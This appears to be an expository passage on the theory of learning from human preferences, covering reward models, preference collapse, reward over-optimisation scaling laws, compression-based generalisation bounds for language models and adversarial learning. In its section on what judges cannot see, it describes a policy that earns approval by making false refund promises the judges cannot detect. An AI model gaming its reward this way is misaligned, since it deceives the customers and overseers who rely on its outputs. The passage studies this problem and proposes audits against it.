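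The method estimates the rewards and the reliability scores together, and it gives confidence intervals for the rewards. A pessimistic rule that picks, from several replies, the one with the highest lower confidence limit has an expected shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the rewards and reliability scores are linear in known features, that the starting guess is close to the truth, and that all judges want the same thing and differ only in how consistently they choose it.

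People often want different things. Suppose 60% of customers prefer formal replies and 40% prefer friendly ones. The formal reply's reward is then 0.41 higher, and with a penalty weight of β = 0.1 the best policy writes it 98% of the time. Only β = 1 would reproduce the 60–40 split. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), describes the extreme case with no penalty, where the policy always writes the majority's favourite, as preference collapse.

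Majority preferences can form a cycle when people fall into three equal groups. If the groups rank three replies ABC, BCA and CAB, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards fits these choices, because A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A. Wu and colleagues' theorem covers such cases by changing the goal to a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, after allowing for the penalty. In this example, that policy would write each reply a third of the time if the reference model did too.

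Pairwise choices may also not show that the judges fall into groups. If half of the judges rank the replies ABC and the other half CBA, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if judges are spread evenly over all six possible rankings. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that pairwise choices can't identify the different types of judge in general, and that the company needs rankings of three or more replies to do so.

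If the company already knows who belongs to which group, it can train a reward model for each. Latham and Moharrami maximise one group's average reward while keeping another's above a set minimum, and they bound both the shortfall in the first group's reward and any violation of the second group's minimum. The main term in their bound on the rewards' error is 43 times as large when rewards range from −3 to 3 as when they range from −1 to 1. When two replies are six points apart, judges choose the one with the higher reward 99.8% of the time, so it is hard to estimate the exact size of the gap from their choices.

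Latham and Moharrami acknowledge that their minimum applies to the group's average over all prompts, so a particular reply can still be bad for someone. Their confidence bound also requires rewards that are linear in fixed features. Most companies use neural reward models whose features change during training, and the bound does not automatically apply to these.

### What the judges can't see

The staff who compare draft replies see only the text. They may prefer the reply that promises a refund because a customer would like it, without knowing that the company won't pay. Their choices can follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with an apparent reward that is high for false promises. The reward model will learn this apparent reward and predict the staff's choices very well in new comparisons.

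None of the repairs described so far solves this problem, which is the same one the company has when staff mark every invoice as spam. More comparisons only make the estimate of the apparent reward more precise. Fresh comparisons of the policy's own replies contain more false promises, and the same staff will prefer them again. Pessimism fails too, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. A single reliability score cannot describe a judge who is right about tone and wrong about refunds.

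Tang and colleagues' bound still holds here, because it measures the reward model's error against the true reward. But the company would need to know about the false promises to put the correct error into the formula.

The company can give the judges the information they lack, for example by showing them the refund policy next to each draft. It can also have an expert check a random sample of the finished policy's replies. With 500 replies, the margin of error for the share that contain false promises is 6.1 percentage points, as in the audit of 500 messages. For the policy with β = 0.1 in the refund example, the expert would find about 65 such replies. This check needs no coverage coefficient because the replies come from the policy itself.

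### How far to optimise

The refund example follows the pattern researchers call reward over-optimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the true reward falls. Measuring this with people would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

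For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

d × (a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. If a is twice b, for instance, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 and falls back to its starting value at about 55. Larger policies gained less from the training, but over-optimised by about the same amount.

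The KL penalty was less useful in that experiment than its role in the theory suggests. It let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from the reference model, but it didn't measurably improve the gold score at that distance. Training without the penalty and stopping at the right distance could have worked as well.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer replies didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

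Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. In their theory, the rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. After M comparisons, a policy with a KL divergence of at most K can improve on the reference model's average reward by at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

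where p is the share of all replies that are suitable for a given prompt.

The proof combines two limits. First, a policy that stays within K of the reference model can't gain more than σ√(2K), even if it is chosen with every reward known. Second, because rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about replies that nobody compared, so the expected reward of each is the mean. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the suitable replies that people compared. There are about 2pM of these, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean.

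With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1/1,000, the limit is 3.6 standard deviations, and increasing the KL divergence beyond about 6.4 can't raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.2. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with the logarithm of M, so doubling the comparisons justifies adding only about 0.7 to the permitted KL divergence.

They tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The data came from 1,000 varied prompts with 600 replies each, paired into up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted growth with √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fitted better than growth in proportion to M or √M. This pattern held for different proxy sizes, for noisy choices, and for two ways of optimising the policy.

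Such a close fit is surprising, because the theory assumes that comparing two replies gives no information about a third, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise to new replies. The formula is probably a good guide to how slowly extra comparisons help, but a weaker guide to how much a company can safely optimise with human judges. The gold model both supplied the choices and scored the results, so if it had scored false refund promises highly, producing them would have counted as a success.

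## Can capacity measures give useful numbers for large models?

The capacity term in most generalisation bounds, such as ln M or the VC dimension, is small for the twenty-word spam filters. For a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable parameters, it is usually so large that the bound is vacuous.

For example, one small version of the image classifier Inception has 1,649,402 parameters. A network's VC dimension grows with its number of parameters. If the two were equal, the VC bound for a yes-or-no task would limit the gap between risk and empirical risk to about 1,900% after training on 50,000 images. Lowering the limit to 5% would take about 15 billion images.

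### Networks that can memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether training finds only simple patterns even in a network that could represent complicated ones, which could make the bound too cautious. They gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label and trained with the same settings they had used for the true labels. With the true labels, Inception classified all the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. With random labels, it again fitted every training image, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives with ten classes. A larger version of Inception fitted 95.2% of a million random labels on ImageNet.

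The VC dimension and Rademacher complexity of a class don't depend on the labels, so a bound that uses only these measures has the same value in the true-label and random-label experiments. With random labels, the generalisation gap was about 90 percentage points. A valid bound must be at least that large, so it can't show that the gap with true labels was only 14 points.

Labelling mistakes cause another problem, because a network that fits noisy labels perfectly has a generalisation gap at least as large as the noise rate (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). If staff mislabel a fifth of the mail at random, a filter with no training errors has a gap of at least 20 percentage points, however much mail it trained on.

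Zhu, Rogers and Gibson (2009), in *Human Rademacher Complexity*, had already given people a similar test. They gave each of 80 students a sheet of 5 to 40 words or shapes with random labels, and three minutes to study it. The students then did some arithmetic before labelling the same items themselves. How well they reproduced the labels gives an estimate of the Rademacher complexity of human learners, assuming all students can think of the same rules and do their best.

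The resulting bound held for all 40 students who later learned real rules. It was vacuous with five examples, but with 40 shapes it limited some students' error to 34%. People can also overfit. Students who saw five words labelled by length got all five right, then mislabelled between 26% and 69% of new words. A company's labellers could overfit in the same way if they are trained with a handful of examples.

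### Counting bits instead of parameters

A bound can be much tighter if it depends on the particular model that training produced. One such bound uses the model's description length, which is the number of bits needed to write the model down.

Before seeing any data, someone chooses a code that gives each possible model its own string of bits, with no string forming the start of another. Kraft's inequality then guarantees that the sum of 2^(−length) over all models is at most one. The proof for the word filters divided the failure probability δ equally among the M filters. The new proof instead gives a model with a description of C bits the share δ × 2^(−C), and these shares still add up to at most δ. For a model with no training errors, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states the result as

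risk ≤ (C·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

A word filter takes 20 bits to describe, one for each suspicious word, and 20 × ln 2 is 13.86, the same as ln M. With 338 messages, the limit is again 5%. If the model makes some training errors, the gap is at most √((C·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). Neither formula includes the number of parameters, so a billion-parameter network that can be described in 20 bits gets the same bound as the word filter.

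The code must not depend on the data. Otherwise someone could train a network and then assign it the one-bit codeword "0". For the network that memorised 50,000 random labels, the formula would then give an error bound below 0.01%, although the true error is about 90%.

Choosing a code is therefore a bet on which models will fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a code can give almost any model a short description by giving others long ones, so no model is simple in itself. A small bound is still a valid guarantee if the code was chosen before seeing the data, but it doesn't explain why models with short descriptions in that code fit real data.

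Finding a short description of a network is hard, but Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, estimate the description's length from the training data alone. They train on one block of data, measure the log loss on the next block, add that block to the training data, and repeat. They then subtract the final network's loss on the same labels from the total. For networks that fit their data almost perfectly, they prove that the expected difference is an upper bound on a form of description length. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the difference correlated with generalisation error at over 0.9. The estimate is useful for comparing networks, but the correlation does not bound the error of any one network.

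### From image classifiers to language models

According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for neural networks in 2017. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) extended such bounds to networks of practical size by compressing the networks, but the results were far from tight. The 2018 paper estimates that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would need to be compressed to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size achieved, for the bound to be sharp. With 1.2 million images, the simple formula would then limit the gap between training and test accuracy to about 27 percentage points, when the true gap is 20.

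Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, produced the first non-vacuous bounds for language models trained to predict the next token. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so they counted each document as one example. The log loss has no upper limit, so they mixed a small uniform probability into every prediction to keep each token's probability away from zero. To keep the trained network's description short, they allowed training to change the network only in a limited number of random directions. The bounds were better than random guessing for models with over 800 million parameters, and larger models often had tighter bounds.

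*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) notes that such heavily compressed models wrote poor text, so their bounds may reveal little about better models. It obtained non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters by counting tokens instead of documents. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports bounds that become tighter as models grow. The certified gap was 0.26 nats (the units of log loss) for a model of 247 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

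A description can be much shorter if the reader already has most of the information. In one test by Bertran and colleagues, an AI agent produced a language model with about 30 unusual settings. A fresh agent needed only a 16-token summary to match that model, because it had the training data and had knowledge of the usual methods. With an eight-token summary, performance dropped sharply. The 16-token summary gives a bound for the validation data that guided the original agent, but not for the training data, because the fresh agent also used that data.

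### A bound for reinforcement learning

A company that fine-tunes an existing model needs to describe only its changes to that model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) uses this to bound the accuracy of models trained with rewards that a program assigns. The program might compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, or run tests on code, and give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

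Suppose the company has m random prompts, the model writes n outputs for each, and the update to the model takes C bits. With probability 1 − δ, for every possible update at once,

expected reward ≥ measured reward − (1 + 1/√n) × √((C·ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)).

The term 2 ln C allows for marking where the description ends. With 10,000 prompts, 64 outputs each and δ = 0.05, a 100-bit update gives

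1.125 × √((69.3 + 9.2 + 3.7) / 20,000) = 0.07.

For a 1,000-bit update, the penalty is 0.21, so a measured accuracy of 80% would guarantee only that accuracy is at least 59%. With the shorter update, the same measurement would guarantee at least 73%.

A language model chooses tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the update, and the proof has to account for this. Zhu, Alur and Kang use the Gumbel-max trick to separate the randomness from the model. They draw a random number from a fixed distribution for every possible token at every position, add it to the model's score for that token, and pick the token with the highest total at each position.

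Suppose a model gives "yes" a score of 1 and "no" a score of 0, and the random numbers added to them are 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the model writes "yes", which has the higher total. If the score for "yes" were 0.5, the same random numbers would make it write "no". Over many draws, the original scores produce "yes" 73% of the time, as in ordinary sampling. Once the random numbers are fixed, the prompt and the update determine the whole text. The proof can therefore apply Hoeffding's inequality to the prompts and to the random numbers, dividing the failure probability among updates according to their description lengths.

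To get a short update that still performs well, they use the following pipeline:

1. Train a teacher by reinforcement learning, using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen base model.
2. Let a student write answers and train it to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. This is called on-policy distillation, and it gives the student much more detailed feedback than one reward per answer.
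3. Restrict the student's changes to a tiny adapter with 16 adjustable numbers in each of 249 parts of the model, or 3,984 in all. The base model and a fixed random seed determine everything else.
4. Round each number to one of five levels, a step called quantisation, and compress the list.

The adapter, TinyLoRA, comes from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), which found that updates of less than a kilobyte often perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning. The company can use a teacher of any complexity, because only the student's update counts towards C.

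Zhu, Alur and Kang tested the pipeline on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters. The last column below comes from applying their theorem to their figures. It includes 2.2 points for sampling error, because they measured accuracy on 4,096 prompts.

| Task | Prompts | Update, in bits | Penalty, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
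| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These penalties match the reported gap of 6 to 11 points between the students' measured and guaranteed accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy, and the students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Without distillation, the bounds were 15% lower on average. With an ordinary LoRA adapter on the same base model, they were vacuous at every level of rounding.

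The method needs a very large number of prompts. With 10,000 prompts instead of 456,285, the penalty for the mathematics update would be 58 points before any allowance for sampling.

An ordinary test on unused prompts would also have given a tighter guarantee. Each training run had 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so it used at most 12,800 prompts and left most of each dataset unused. For prompts that had no influence on the update, Zhu, Alur and Kang prove a bound without the description-length term. With 4,096 such prompts and 64 outputs each, the penalty is 2.4 points. The compression bound is therefore most useful when a company has no unused prompts left.

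Both bounds assume that the base model doesn't depend on the prompts used for the measurement. This may not hold for the general-knowledge task, which includes questions from MMLU, a public benchmark several years older than Qwen3.5-4B. If those questions were in the base model's initial training data, the bounds don't strictly apply.

### Replacing the checker with people

The theorem can still hold when people rather than a program approve or reject the answers, as long as their standards stay the same. Random mistakes by these judges don't invalidate it if the mistakes are independent of the model, because the proof can treat them as additional random numbers. But the theorem doesn't cover judges who become stricter between training and use.

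The bound holds for every update at once, so people can steer the training however they like, including by stopping it early, changing the learning rate, rewriting answers or training on extra examples. Zhu, Alur and Kang, for instance, trained the database model with a reward of −1 for malformed answers, then reported a bound on its plain accuracy. However, the final update must still be short. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* found that tiny updates work less well outside reinforcement learning, so training a model to imitate people's edits may require much longer ones.

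The guarantee holds only if people don't choose which prompts count after seeing the model's failures. Suppose the model answers 7,000 of 10,000 random prompts acceptably, and staff delete 2,000 of the failed prompts as unfair. The measured approval rate rises from 70% to 87.5%. For a 100-bit update, the formula would appear to guarantee 79%, although the true rate may still be 70%. Staff can safely use the failures to improve training, as long as they measure the final approval rate on all the original prompts.

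People must also fix the code before seeing the data, but they can list several codes beforehand and choose among them later. Zhu, Alur and Kang considered ten possible numbers of rounding levels and added 4 bits to the description to identify the one they used. For a 1,000-bit update with 10,000 prompts, those 4 bits raise the penalty by only 0.0004.

If the reward is human approval, the bound guarantees only approval, so it can't rule out false refund promises that the judges fail to recognise. Using a reward model instead of judges brings back the problem of reward shift. The company must also train that reward model on other prompts, because the theorem requires a reward that doesn't depend on the sample.

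The case for a compression bound is even weaker when people judge the outputs, because they have to read the finished model's new outputs whichever prompts the company uses. In the experiments, the program checked 64 outputs for each of 4,096 prompts, or 262,144 per task. If people instead judged one output for each of 4,096 fresh random prompts, they would know the approval rate to within 2.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, however large the update was.

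### When an opponent chooses the examples

The right capacity measure also depends on how the data arrive. The strategic VC dimension applies when people alter their inputs, and the disagreement coefficient applies when a program chooses which labels to request. The Littlestone dimension applies when an opponent chooses each example after seeing the program's earlier answers.

Some filters give each message a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and flag every message above a cut-off. The opponent first sends a message with a score of 0.5. If the filter flags it, the opponent declares it legitimate, which means the right cut-off must be higher, and next sends a message with a score of 0.75. If the filter lets it through, the opponent declares it spam and next sends one with a score of 0.25. The opponent keeps halving the remaining range of possible cut-offs. The filter is wrong every time, even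 though some cut-off always fits all the labels so far.

Active learning uses the same halving to find a cut-off quickly. The range shrinks just as fast here, but the opponent always sends a message inside the remaining range, and a range of real numbers can be halved indefinitely.

The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on every deterministic program while some model in the class still fits all the labels. It is infinite for these cut-offs, although their VC dimension is 1. If the messages are random, 72 are enough for a 95% chance that any cut-off fitting them has an error of at most 5%, but against the opponent no number of messages limits future mistakes.

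The Littlestone dimension of a finite class with M members is at most log₂ M. If suspicion scores allow only 1,024 cut-offs, a program that follows the majority of the surviving filters makes at most 10 mistakes. For the twenty-word filters, both the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension are 20. Alon, Bun, Livni, Malliaris and Moran proved that a class is learnable with the usual form of differential privacy exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Cut-offs over all real numbers have infinite Littlestone dimension, so a program cannot learn them privately in this sense.

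Many sequences are neither random nor chosen by an adversary. In reinforcement learning, each situation depends on the one before, but the influence of earlier situations may fade. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that depends on the mixing time, which measures how quickly this influence fades. The bound was non-vacuous on several control tasks.

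People who teach a program also tend to choose examples in a pattern. Zhu (2013) reports two experiments on this in *Three Assertions about Interactive Machine Learning*. When 31 people taught a rule about which objects can be grasped, 48% moved from easy examples to hard ones and none concentrated on the boundary. When 32 people taught a rule using lines, 56% concentrated on the boundary. The VC bound assumes random examples, so it doesn't cover either group. A guarantee based on the Littlestone dimension would assume that an opponent chose the examples, although these teachers were trying to help.
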